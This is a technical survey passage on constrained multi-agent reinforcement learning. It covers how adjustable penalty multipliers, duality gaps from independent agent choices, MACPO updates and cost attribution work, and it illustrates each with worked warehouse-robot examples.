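Suppose three robots start with an estimate of 2, their costs are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the limit on the average cost is 0.5. With a step size of 1, their estimates become 2.4, 2.0 and 1.9. The average estimate has risen by 0.1, the amount by which the team exceeded its limit, although no robot had access to the team's cost. If the robots then average their estimates, each gets 2.1, but the next correction makes them differ again, at 2.5, 2.1 and 2.0. The differences disappear only if the step size shrinks towards zero.

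Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates come to agree and that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium. They show that this equilibrium satisfies the limits if the final multiplier lies strictly inside its permitted range. If the multiplier ends at the top of that range, it may be too low to enforce the limits and cannot rise further. They also bound how far the result can fall short of the optimum, but the bound is too loose to be useful because it is always at least 1 and all costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

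The proof's equilibrium condition also compares each agent's own cost with the limit, when it should compare the team's average. Inside the permitted range, this requires every agent's cost to equal the limit exactly, which was impossible in Kahe and Kebriaei's own experiment. Five producers in a simulated market worked together to minimise their average cost, with a cap on their average price-related cost, and one of them contributed nothing to that capped cost. The multipliers still converged, and violations stayed near zero. A condition on the average cost would fit this result better, but the published proof does not establish it.

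### What a discounted limit leaves out

Tabas and colleagues examine what a trained policy guarantees if the multipliers have worked as intended. In their main example, several buildings manage their own energy use but share a connection to the power grid, where the voltage must stay within bounds. The buildings train with central information but cannot communicate afterwards.

Let $C(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is beyond the safety limit, so that the state is safe when $C(x) \le 0$. The usual method subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward and thereby enforces

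$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\, C(x_t)\right] \le 0.$$

This is a weighted average in which step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Tabas and colleagues call the corresponding distribution of states the occupation measure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps have about 63 per cent of the weight, so the limit applies mainly to the near future.

An average also lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. Suppose all four robots charge on the 30-kilowatt cable in a randomly chosen half of the steps, which puts the load 10 kilowatts over capacity, and only two charge in the rest, which puts it 10 kilowatts under. The average of $C$ is zero, so the multiplier doesn't change even though the cable is overloaded half the time.

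The remedy is to change only the penalty in the algorithm. The options are below, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Penalty at each step | What it limits, using the same weights |
|---|---|
| $C(x)$ | The average of $C$ |
| $\mathbf{1}[C(x) \ge a] - \delta$ | The probability of exceeding the limit by $a$ or more, to at most $\delta$ |
| $\max(0,\, C(x) - a) - \delta$ | The average of $C$ in the worst $1-\beta$ share of states, to at most $a + \delta/(1-\beta)$ |

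The last row limits conditional value at risk. With $a = 2$ kilowatts, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the average overload in the worst tenth of states can be at most 3 kilowatts. The charging pattern above would violate the limits enforced by both new penalties. In the probability version, with $a = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the average penalty is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so the multiplier keeps rising until the robots change their behaviour.

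These limits apply to the joint state, so they cover the team and not just each agent. But they still constrain only a weighted average over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, steps from 500 onwards have a combined weight of about 0.7 per cent, so a cable that was permanently overloaded from that point would satisfy a 1 per cent limit. The new penalty also does not limit the chance of at least one overload during a mission.

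To control the chance of breaking any of several limits, Tabas and colleagues propose an indicator that equals 1 only if every limit is exceeded at once. This would miss a state in which the voltage is too high but the cable load is normal. The indicator should instead equal 1 if at least one limit is exceeded.

The experiments used two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region, so the agents could not reach them safely. In five training runs, the agents learned a safe policy faster with the probability penalty than with the original one. In the test of conditional value at risk, the original penalty made the agents give up reward to reduce risk more than necessary. The original penalty can be too weak or too strict because it controls a different quantity from the one the designer cares about.

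### Oscillation, early violations and step size

The aisle example shows that the policy can keep switching even when the average is right. A smaller step size does not stop the switching. With $\alpha = 0.3$ instead of 3, the multiplier eventually stays between 3.975 and 4.2, but the robot still takes the busy aisle every fourth shift and the quiet one otherwise, because its best choice changes entirely from one aisle to the other when the multiplier crosses 4.

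A neural network changes more gradually, but it can still overshoot. Suppose it takes the busy aisle too often and the multiplier climbs to 6. The multiplier is still 6 when the share of busy shifts falls back to 0.25, so the share keeps falling. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering, in which the multiplier also responds directly to the current violation and to how fast the constrained quantity is changing. If the direct response to the violation adds 10 times the current excess, a share of 0.45 raises the multiplier by 2, and this increase disappears as soon as the share returns to 0.25.

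Changing multipliers also make the critic's estimates outdated. If a state promises a reward of 20 and a cost of 3, its penalised value is 14 at a multiplier of 2 but only 8 at a multiplier of 4. A critic that has learned the number 14 must learn again after every change. Tabas and colleagues instead train separate estimates for reward and cost and combine them using the current multiplier:

$$V(x, \lambda) = V_R(x) - \lambda\, V_C(x).$$

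In their tests of the probability limit, this "structured critic" led to safer policies throughout training with either the old or new penalty. It makes the estimates more reliable but does not stop the multiplier from oscillating.

Violations early in training are harder to avoid, because the multiplier usually rises only after the limit has been exceeded. In the aisle example, the robot spends the first two shifts in the busy aisle with $\alpha = 3$ and the first 18 with $\alpha = 0.3$. Starting with a high multiplier makes the robot too cautious at first instead. If the multiplier starts at 9 and $\alpha = 3$, the robot spends seven shifts in the quiet aisle, each with one delivery fewer than the best permitted average. Losing those deliveries to avoid early violations is often worthwhile in a real warehouse, but this approach works only if the designer knows roughly how high the multiplier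 should be and the robot already has information about which route is dangerous.

For certain two-player games with opposed interests, researchers have proved that the total constraint violation during learning grows no faster than a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. With a multiple of 1, the bound would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero, but the total can keep growing.

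Convergence proofs often use smaller step sizes for the multiplier than for the policy, so that the policy has almost adapted to the current penalty before the penalty changes. Kahe and Kebriaei use step sizes of $t^{-0.6}$ for the critic, $t^{-0.75}$ for the policy and $t^{-0.9}$ for the multiplier. At step 10,000, these are about 0.004, 0.001 and 0.00025. With such small steps, the multiplier is slow to recover from a poor initial value. If the team constantly exceeds its limit by 0.1, the multiplier rises by about 1.6 in the first 10,000 steps and by only about 1.5 in the next 990,000.

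An engineer can also accept the oscillation and keep several policies from training. In the aisle example, choosing one of the last four at random before each shift gives the right average of 0.25 near misses. A team of robots needs a shared random draw to do the same, so that they all use policies saved at the same moment. If each robot draws separately, the team may combine policies that never operated together in training, so the average costs measured then no longer apply.

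## Why independent choices can defeat adjustable penalties

Two robots share one charger. In each round, the team earns 1 if exactly one of them charges and 0 otherwise. Each robot must charge in at least half the rounds. If a shared coin flip decides which robot charges, the team meets both requirements and earns 1 in every round.

Without the coin, the robots do much worse. Suppose robot 1 charges with probability $p$ and robot 2, independently, with probability $q$. Both probabilities must be at least 1/2, so let $p = \tfrac12 + x$ and $q = \tfrac12 + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are zero or more. The average reward is

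$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = \tfrac12 - 2xy \le \tfrac12.$$

A primal-dual method, which adjusts one multiplier per limit, does not account for this loss. Let each robot have a cost of 1 in every round in which it does not charge, with a limit of 1/2. With multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the Lagrangian is $1 + (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)/2$ if only robot 1 charges and $1 - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)/2$ if only robot 2 does. These values average 1, so at least one of them is 1 or more for any multipliers. If the multipliers are equal and no greater than 1, no policy has a value above 1. The dual optimum is therefore 1, while independent robots that meet both limits can achieve at most 1/2, so the duality gap is 1/2.

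### Training that never settles

The table shows the first four updates with a step size of 0.2. A robot's multiplier rises by 0.1 when the robot does not charge and falls by 0.1 when it does, with a minimum of zero.

| Update | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Only robot 1, after penalty | Only robot 2, after penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Robot 1 (tie) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | Robot 2 |
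| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Robot 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | Robot 2 |

The robots keep alternating. Averaged over the updates, each robot charges half the time and the team earns 1, so the long-run averages look perfect, but no single policy in the table meets both limits. If an engineer freezes either "only robot 1" or "only robot 2", the other robot never charges. The robots could each pick one of the two saved policies at random, but if they draw separately, they return to $p = q = 1/2$ and a reward of 1/2.

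The single robot in the two-aisle example also switched between policies, but only because training failed to converge to a random policy with the same averages. For the two robots at the charger, no independent policy has the right averages.

The loss grows with the size of the team. If ten robots share the charger and each needs a tenth of the rounds, they still earn 1 by taking turns. If they choose independently, they do best by each charging with probability 0.1. The chance that exactly one of them charges is then $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.39.

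### Why a single agent has no gap

The difference between one agent and several becomes clear in terms of visit frequencies. These are the occupation measure from the previous section, now counted for each pair of a state and an action:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Every discounted return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, $J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)$, and so is every discounted cost. The frequencies must be non-negative and add up to 1, and they must fit the way the environment moves between states:

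$$\sum_a \nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the starting state. All these conditions are linear. For a single agent, the whole constrained problem is therefore a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) attributes the absence of a duality gap to the convexity of the set of possible frequencies. Any mixture of two members of a convex set is also a member, so if one policy has frequencies $\nu_1$ and another has $\nu_2$, some third policy has exactly the frequencies $\tfrac12\nu_1 + \tfrac12\nu_2$. In each state, the third policy follows each of the first two with probability proportional to how often that one visits the state. If the first visits an aisle three times as often as the second,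 the third makes the first one's choice there three quarters of the time.

The Lagrangian is linear in the frequencies and also in the multipliers. By a standard minimax theorem, swapping the maximum over policies and the minimum over multipliers therefore does not change the value, so the gap is zero. The 2019 paper notes that this is not obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy. It also shows that a gap can reappear when a network with a limited number of parameters represents the policy, and that its size depends on how well the network can approximate other policies.

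### What independence adds

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what changes when several agents choose independently. In their model, every agent observes the full state, and its policy depends only on the current state. The visit frequencies must still satisfy all the linear conditions above, but independence adds an equation for every state $s$, joint action $\mathbf a$ and agent $i$:

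$$\nu(s,\mathbf a) \sum_{\mathbf b} \nu(s,\mathbf b) = \sum_{b_i} \nu\big(s,(b_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big) \cdot \sum_{\mathbf b_{-i}} \nu\big(s,(a_i,\mathbf b_{-i})\big).$$

This is the rule that the probability of two independent events both occurring is the product of their probabilities, written in terms of frequencies. It is quadratic because it multiplies frequencies together.

The charger example has only one state. The equation requires the frequency of "only robot 1 charges" to equal the share of rounds in which robot 1 charges times the share in which robot 2 does not. The policies "only robot 1" and "only robot 2" both satisfy it, since $1 = 1 \times 1$ and $0 = 0 \times 0$. An equal mixture of the two does not, because the frequency is 1/2 and the product is only 1/4. The set of possible frequencies is therefore no longer convex, and the minimax theorem does not apply.

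Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems with such equations. The difficulty comes from combining limits with independent choices. With limits but only one agent, the problem is a linear program. Without limits, a team has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, and any deterministic joint policy is a product policy because there is no randomness for the agents to share.

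The same fact explains why the value computed with the best multipliers can be higher than independent agents can achieve. Once the multipliers are fixed, the limits are part of the reward, and the team faces an ordinary problem with a deterministic solution, so allowing correlated choices would not raise its value. The value at the best multipliers therefore always equals that of the best correlated policy, even if the agents cannot carry out that policy. So the gap is positive exactly when none of the best correlated policies is a product policy.

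Their own example has two agents with two actions each. In warehouse terms, two robots must meet in aisle A or aisle B to lift a load, and the team earns 1 whenever they choose the same aisle. The discount factor is 1/2, so the largest possible total is 2. Each aisle must contribute at least 1/8 to the total, so the robots must meet in each aisle in at least one sixteenth of the rounds. With a shared draw, they always meet and earn 2. Without a shared draw, each robot can choose A with probability 1/4. They then meet in A one sixteenth of the time and in B nine sixteenths of the time, for a total of $2 \times \tfrac{10}{16} = \tfrac54$. No independent policy does better, so the gap is 3/4.

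### How far training can miss the limits

Chen and colleagues also re-examined what primal-dual training guarantees when there is a gap $\Delta$. After $T$ updates, the algorithm picks one of its policies at random. Its expected reward falls short of the best independent policy by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which vanishes with more training. Their bound on the violations does not vanish:

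$$\sum_k \lambda_k^{\max}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{violation of limit } k\big] \le \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt T} + 2\Delta.$$

Each violation on the left is weighted by $\lambda_k^{\max}$, the highest value the algorithm allows for the multiplier. This weight is large when even the safest policy barely meets the limit, so the raw violation can be much smaller than twice the gap.

Even so, the bound appears too optimistic. In the two-aisle meeting example, an independent policy can exceed both requirements by 3/8, which gives weights of about 14.7. Twice the gap is 1.5, so the expected violations after long training should total at most about $1.5/14.7 \approx 0.10$. But the algorithm alternates between "always A" and "always B", and each of these policies neglects one aisle completely, missing that aisle's requirement by 0.125.

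The proof compares the algorithm's multipliers with a reference value that must stay fixed throughout training, but it chooses a new value for each update. With a single fixed value, the same argument bounds how far the average over all updates violates the constraint. This weaker result is consistent with the charger example, where the average is safe but neither policy is.

### Training without multipliers

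To avoid the gap, Chen and colleagues propose a method that has no multipliers. Before each update, it checks the limits in random order. If it finds one that the current policy misses by more than a set tolerance, it improves the policy on that limit alone. Otherwise, it improves the reward. Every agent $i$ updates its own probabilities by

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) \ \leftarrow\ \frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\alpha\, Q_i(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{b_i} \pi_i(b_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\alpha\, Q_i(s,b_i)\big)},$$

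where $\alpha$ is the step size and $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the total that the team can expect if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others follow their current policies. Suppose a robot is equally likely to charge or wait, and charging is worth 1 more. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one update raises its probability of charging from 0.5 to about 0.525.

This method has an error term of its own, because each agent judges its action as if the others would carry on as before. If both robots in the charger example always charge, the team earns nothing. Either robot could raise the reward to 1 by waiting. Their separate calculations add up to a gain of 2, but if both wait, the team still earns nothing. Chen and colleagues call the largest such discrepancy the advantage gap, $\zeta$. Their bounds on lost reward and on violations contain the terms

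$$\frac{\zeta_0}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\max_k \zeta_k}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\zeta_0$ belongs to the reward and $\zeta_k$ to limit $k$. More training does not remove these terms. They are zero only if the team's value splits into a separate contribution from each agent.

In the charger example, whether robot 1 has charged enough depends on robot 1 alone, so $\zeta_k = 0$ for both limits, and the bound on violations shrinks to zero with training. The bound on lost reward is useless because the discrepancy of 2 in the reward is larger than the reward. The method searches only among independent policies, so it can earn at most 1/2, compared with the reward of 1 that the shared coin earns.

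Neither method is always better. In the example with the gap of 3/4, every policy that primal-dual training produces breaks a limit. The method without multipliers comes close to the best independent policy if it starts within a certain range and takes small steps. In simulations from five such starting points, the policy met both limits after about 2,500 updates.

A second example reverses the result. The robots earn a reward only for meeting in aisle A, and they must choose the same aisle at least 90 per cent of the time. Primal-dual training finds the optimal policy, "always A", in its first update. The other method can fail to find it. Suppose robot 1 starts by choosing A with probability 0.2 and robot 2 with probability 0.8. Each robot moves towards what the other is doing, so robot 1 chooses A more often and robot 2 less often. When they reach 0.5 each, neither aisle looks better to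 either robot, and they stop learning while still missing each other half the time. This happens whenever the two starting probabilities add up to 1, which includes the common choice of starting with equal probabilities for all actions.

### Sharing a coin or a clock

The simplest way to close the gap is to give the agents a shared source of randomness. The two robots can load the same list of coin tosses before a shift and read one entry per round, so they don't need to communicate while they work. The training algorithm can treat the shared entry as part of the state, and each robot still chooses its own action.

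A shared clock can also coordinate the robots, without randomness, if the limit applies over many rounds. Robot 1 charges in odd rounds and robot 2 in even ones. But a clock is more fragile than a shared list of coin tosses. If one robot miscounts by one round, both charge in the same rounds and neither charges in the others, so the reward drops from 1 to 0. If a robot loses its place in the list of coin tosses, the choices become independent and the reward drops to 1/2.

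With either device, the robots can coordinate based only on what they both know. If robot 2's battery is almost empty and robot 1 can't tell, the coin will still give robot 1 half the turns.

### Multipliers that keep cycling

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025) deliberately let the multipliers keep cycling after training. There are more zones to patrol than robots, and each zone needs at least one robot present for a given share of the time.

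Agorio and colleagues designed the method for a different difficulty, which can affect even a single robot. Suppose one robot must divide its time between two zones. With unequal multipliers, it always goes to the zone with the higher one. With equal multipliers, dividing its time is optimal, but so is staying in one zone forever. Even the best multipliers do not determine which of these policies the robot follows. Agorio and colleagues take a zero duality gap as given from earlier work, so their argument does not address the gap that independence causes.

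Their solution makes the multipliers an input to each robot's policy. During training, the algorithm draws the multipliers at random, so the robots learn what to do for many values. In operation, the multiplier of a neglected zone rises until a robot goes there, and then falls. Applied to the charger, this rule would send whichever robot has the higher multiplier. The multipliers would then act as a shared record of whose turn it is, which would also close the gap between the two robots.

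This works only if the robots have similar values for the multipliers. A robot in a zone records a 1 for that zone and passes it to any robot within radio range, which passes it on in turn. After every $T_0$ steps, each robot updates its own copy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ (1-\alpha)\lambda + \eta\,\big(c - \hat r\big)\Big),$$

where $c$ is the required share of visits to a zone, $\hat r$ is the share that the robot has heard about, and $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $1-\alpha$ makes old errors fade. Without it, every lost message would leave a permanent difference between the copies. Lost messages can only make $\hat r$ too low, so robots may visit a zone more than necessary, but they do not wrongly assume that someone has been there.

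Agorio and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run share of visits to each of the $M$ zones is at least $c - \sqrt{\alpha M}$. The proof assumes that training is accurate enough, that a robot can stay in any zone it reaches, that the required shares total at most one less than the number of robots, and that $\alpha$ is large enough for the quality of the radio links.

The method was tested in simulation with five robots and six zones on the floor plan of a university building. Depending on the zone, visits were required 10 to 60 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the permitted shortfall is $\sqrt{0.06} \approx 0.245$, so the theorem guarantees no visits to the two least demanding zones, and visits to the most demanding one only about 36 per cent of the time. The robots did much better, meeting the targets for all six zones in each of five runs of 40,000 steps. When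 the radios' range through walls was too short, however, at least one zone fell below its target.

The result applies to the actual history of visits, which makes it stronger than a limit on an expected value. But it only concerns a long-run average, which may be enough for a patrol but not for a cable that must never overload.

### Large teams

In a large team, independent choices partly average out, as they did for the vehicles on a shared power supply. If each of $n$ robots charges with probability 1/2, the share that charges has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 5 percentage points for 100 robots and half a percentage point for 10,000.

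Mean-field methods build on this. They replace the individual agents with the distribution of agents over states and actions, so that the algorithm has to find only one policy for a typical agent. Washim Mondal, Vaneet Aggarwal and Satish Ukkusuri extended the approach to constrained teams in 2022. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the approximation turns the team's policy into a central one, which a primal-dual algorithm can then learn. For $N$ interchangeable agents, each with $|X|$ possible states and $|U|$ possible actions, the approximation error is at most proportional to

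$$\frac{\sqrt{|X|} + \sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}.$$

Quadrupling the number of agents therefore halves the bound. The charger example shows why the result requires rewards and costs that change smoothly with the distribution. If the reward falls gradually from 1 when half the robots charge to 0 when all or none do, 100 independent robots earn about 0.92 on average and 10,000 earn about 0.99. If the team earns 1 only when exactly half the robots charge, the averages are about 0.08 and 0.008. A breaker that trips at a fixed load is closer to the second case.

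### Papers that find no gap for teams

Several papers claim that constrained teams have no duality gap. Some of them allow correlated policies, so their claim doesn't conflict with the gap that can arise when agents choose independently. The visit frequencies of correlated policies form a convex set, as they do for a single agent. Ziyi Chen, Shaocong Ma and Yi Zhou relied on this in 2022 to develop a primal-dual method for correlated equilibria, in which a common signal may coordinate the agents.

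Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, prove a zero gap for teams with partial observations and explicitly exclude common randomness, which is harder to reconcile. Their policies may change over time and depend on past observations, which Chen and colleagues do not allow. This flexibility closes the gap in some cases. With a discount factor of 1/2, the first round counts as much as all later rounds together, so robot 1 can charge in the first round and robot 2 in all the others. Both meet their limits, and the team earns the full reward.

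But robots that choose only once cannot use time in place of a shared coin. Suppose each robot decides at the start of a shift whether to charge throughout it, and the limits apply to the expected share of time. Robots with a shared coin still earn 1, and independent robots still earn at most 1/2, whatever the discount factor. This case meets the theorem's assumptions but contradicts its conclusion.

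The problem seems to lie in how the proof mixes policies. It lets each agent draw a policy at random, independently of the others, and then applies a minimax theorem that needs a convex set. The set of independent draws is not convex, because mixing "only robot 1" with "only robot 2" gives a result outside it, as the quadratic equation showed. The theorem would hold if the agents could draw their policies together, or if they all observed some suitable random event, such as the last digit of each new order number.

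Alatur and colleagues found a positive gap in constrained potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks how each agent's return changes when that agent changes its policy. A team with one shared reward is the simplest case. In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (2025), Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim that the gap is zero if each agent can always bring the shared cost safely below its limit, whatever the others do.

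A small example suggests that this condition is not enough. Two robots carry a load together. If both take the busy aisle, they earn 1 and cause one near miss. If both take the quiet aisle, they earn 0.9 and cause none, and if they separate, they earn nothing. The limit is an average of 0.25 near misses per trip. Either robot can prevent all near misses by taking the quiet aisle, so the condition holds. If the robots share a random draw, they can take the busy aisle together on a quarter of their trips and earn an average of 0.925. If they choose independently, the most they can earn is 0.9, by always taking the quiet aisle. The best multiplier, 0.1, gives an upper bound of 0.925, which is 0.025 more than independent robots can earn.

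Feng and colleagues define a solution as a product policy, but their proof treats the set of behaviours as convex, which is true only of correlated policies. Their analysis of the algorithm applies duality only to one agent's best response while the others stay fixed, which is sound because a single agent's problem has no duality gap. However, their bound on violations also uses a new reference multiplier for each update, so it has the same weakness as the bound by Chen and colleagues.

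Better networks do not solve the problem either. Kahe and Kebriaei estimate the gap by summing the individual agents' errors, which depend on how closely their networks can approximate every policy in a given class. This sum is a valid bound only if the class consists of product policies. Even with perfect networks for both robots, the probabilities of the four joint actions at the charger differ from those of the shared coin by a total of at least 0.83, out of a possible 2.

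## Limiting each policy update and dividing responsibility

Suppose a team's expected cost is 0.4 below its limit, and robots 1 and 2 each find a faster route that adds 0.3 to the cost. Each robot calculates that its own change is safe, which is correct only if the other robot keeps its current policy. If both robots change in the same update, the cost rises by 0.6 and exceeds the limit by 0.2.

The robots can avoid this by updating in turn. Robot 1 changes first, which leaves 0.1 of slack. Robot 2 then uses robot 1's new policy to look for a change that adds at most 0.1. This approach is meant to keep each update from causing a violation, whereas adjustable penalties usually rise only after one has occurred.

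### Updating in turn

Rewards cause the same difficulty. When both robots in the earlier charger example always charge, either one can raise the team's reward from 0 to 1 by waiting, but not if the other also waits.

The remedy is to split the team's advantage into successive contributions:

$$A(s, a_1, a_2) = A^1(s, a_1) + A^2(s, a_1, a_2).$$

The first term is the gain if robot 1 takes action $a_1$ while robot 2 follows its current policy. The second is the further gain from $a_2$, given $a_1$. If robot 1 waits, its contribution is 1. If robot 2 then waits too, its contribution is $-1$, so the total is correctly zero, and robot 2 does better if it keeps charging. The split works for any number of agents in any order. It needs no assumption about the reward because the intermediate values cancel.

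Gu and colleagues combined this split with cost limits in multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), which they presented in 2021 and published in revised form in 2023. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, MACPO updates the agents one at a time in random order, so that each update takes into account the new policies of the agents already updated.

### One agent's turn

MACPO treats an agent's turn as a small optimisation problem. If $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters of the agent's policy, the agent solves

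$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_j + b_j^\top \Delta \le 0 \ \text{ for every cost } j, \qquad \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward, so $g^\top\Delta$ is the predicted gain. The number $d_j$ is the agent's current cost minus its limit, and $b_j$ is the gradient of that cost. The last condition limits how much the policy may change. It approximates the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

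$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

If a robot raises its probability of charging from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the divergence is about 0.02.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the step can have a length of at most 1. Raising either parameter by 1 would add 1 to the reward, but raising the first would also add 1 to the cost, which can rise by only 0.1 before reaching its limit. Without the cost limit, the best step would be about $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a gain of 1.41. With the limit, it is about $(0.1, 0.99)$, which keeps most of that gain (1.09) by mainly changing the second parameter, which does not affect the cost.

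The solution uses multipliers, but MACPO calculates new ones for every update instead of adjusting old ones. Real networks have thousands of parameters, and the size of the matrix $H$ grows with the square of that number, so MACPO finds the step direction with the iterative conjugate gradient algorithm.

The straight-line predictions are accurate only for small changes, so a line search tries the full step and keeps shrinking it until the sampled data show a better reward and costs within the limits. If the update is still infeasible, MACPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the bound on policy change allows. In the example, this step would be $(-1, 0)$. Gu and colleagues give a recovery formula only for agents with a single cost.

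### What the theorem covers

The safety proof concerns an idealised algorithm without these approximations. It rests on a bound for each agent's expected cost when the team changes from policy $\pi$ to policy $\bar\pi$:

$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu \sum_{h=1}^n D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max |A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $L^i_j$ is the predicted effect of agent $i$'s own policy change. The sum is a safety margin for the changes of all the agents, where each $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest divergence in any state. Before each agent's turn, the algorithm calculates how far that agent's policy may change without using up another agent's slack. By the theorem, the team's reward never falls from one update to the next, and every agent stays within all its limits throughout training.

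The guarantee requires exact advantages for all states and actions, exact optimisation and a team that is safe at the start. The pseudocode permits an unsafe start, but then the guarantee does not apply.

The permitted steps are also tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. Even if the predicted cost stays the same, 0.4 of slack allows a total divergence of only about 0.00001. A robot that charges with probability 0.5 could raise that probability to about 0.502. Gu and colleagues allowed an average divergence of 0.0065 in most of their experiments, more than 600 times as much, which would let the probability rise to about 0.557.

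The 2021 proof also seems to have a gap that smaller policy updates do not close. Suppose robot 2 can take a shortcut that leaves a pallet in robot 1's way, and robot 1 then has a near miss at the next step whatever it does. Because robot 1's actions do not affect its cost, $L$ and $\nu$ are both zero, and the bound implies that its cost cannot rise. But if robot 2 takes the shortcut with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, robot 1's expected near misses rise from 0.1 to 0.5, before discounting. The bound uses an advantage that depends only on robot 1's action, while the underlying single-agent theorem needs one that depends on the joint action. Updating the robots' policies one at a time does not help, because robot 2 never calculates how its action affects robot 1's cost.

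Sampling also introduces errors. In the locomotion experiments, each update used 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. A policy that makes the robot fall over in one episode in 20 would produce no falls in 16 episodes about 44 per cent of the time, and the line search would then accept it as safe. Zheng and colleagues also warn that MACPO's practical updates do not guarantee safety in every run. Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints "hard" because each update has to meet them, but the constraints limit an expected cost, so they are soft in the sense used here.

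### Robots with several controllers

Gu and colleagues built a benchmark on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to test MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Each task divides one robot's joints among several agents. In "Ant 4x2", for example, four agents control two joints each. The agents share a reward for moving forward and receive a cost of 1 for every unsafe step.

| Robot | Unsafe step | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
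| Ant, in a corridor 10 metres wide | Less than 1.8 metres from a wall, or fallen over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant, in a corridor 9 metres wide | The same | 1 |
| HalfCheetah, among moving bombs | Less than 9 metres from a bomb | 5 |

They divided each robot among agents in three ways and trained every method five times. Both safe methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started with unsafe policies and soon brought costs down to about zero, while three methods that ignore costs (MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO) violated the constraints heavily. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. Neither earned more than HAPPO, which updates agents in turn. In a further test, several agents controlled two robot arms that had to put a peg in a hole, and both safe methods again reached costs near zero.

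These were early results for safe learning in teams, and they provide little evidence about separate robots. The costs depend on the position of one shared body, so an unsafe step is unsafe for every agent. This doesn't match the theory, in which each agent's cost depends on its own action. The benchmark also cannot test whether one agent's limit protects another.

Later studies used both methods as baselines, usually with less favourable results. *SafeDiSTL* and a study of two walking robots, both discussed below, found that MACPO rarely completed their tasks. Researchers still use MACPO as a reference. For example, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates its update rule in work on attacks, covered in a later section.

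### Who caused the cost?

When agents update in turn, each can account for changes that others have already made. But this does not show which agent caused a violation in the data, such as the collision in the earlier example of three robots carrying a payload.

The SafeDiSTL method of Zheng and colleagues, from October 2026, divides a team cost in three steps. It starts with a rule in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that change over time. For the rule "the payload always keeps its distance from the obstacle", the robustness of an episode is the smallest safety margin at any step. If the margins at five steps are 4, 1, $-2$, $-1$ and $-3$ centimetres, the episode's robustness is $-3$ and its cost is 3.

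The method then assigns this cost to the steps at which the worst violation so far increases. The running maximum is 0, 0, 2, 2 and 3, so the step costs are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the episode's cost of 3. The fourth step has a cost of 0 because an earlier violation was worse. A payload that has gone 3 centimetres too far could therefore stay there for the rest of the episode without adding to the cost, which may be acceptable for a brief contact but not for an overloaded cable.

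Finally, the method divides each increase among the agents. It calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action would have affected the robustness of the whole episode, including delayed effects. If $z_{i,t}$ is the size of that influence and $\Delta c_t$ is the increase, agent $i$ receives

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N \,\Delta c_t\, \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_k z_{k,t}},$$

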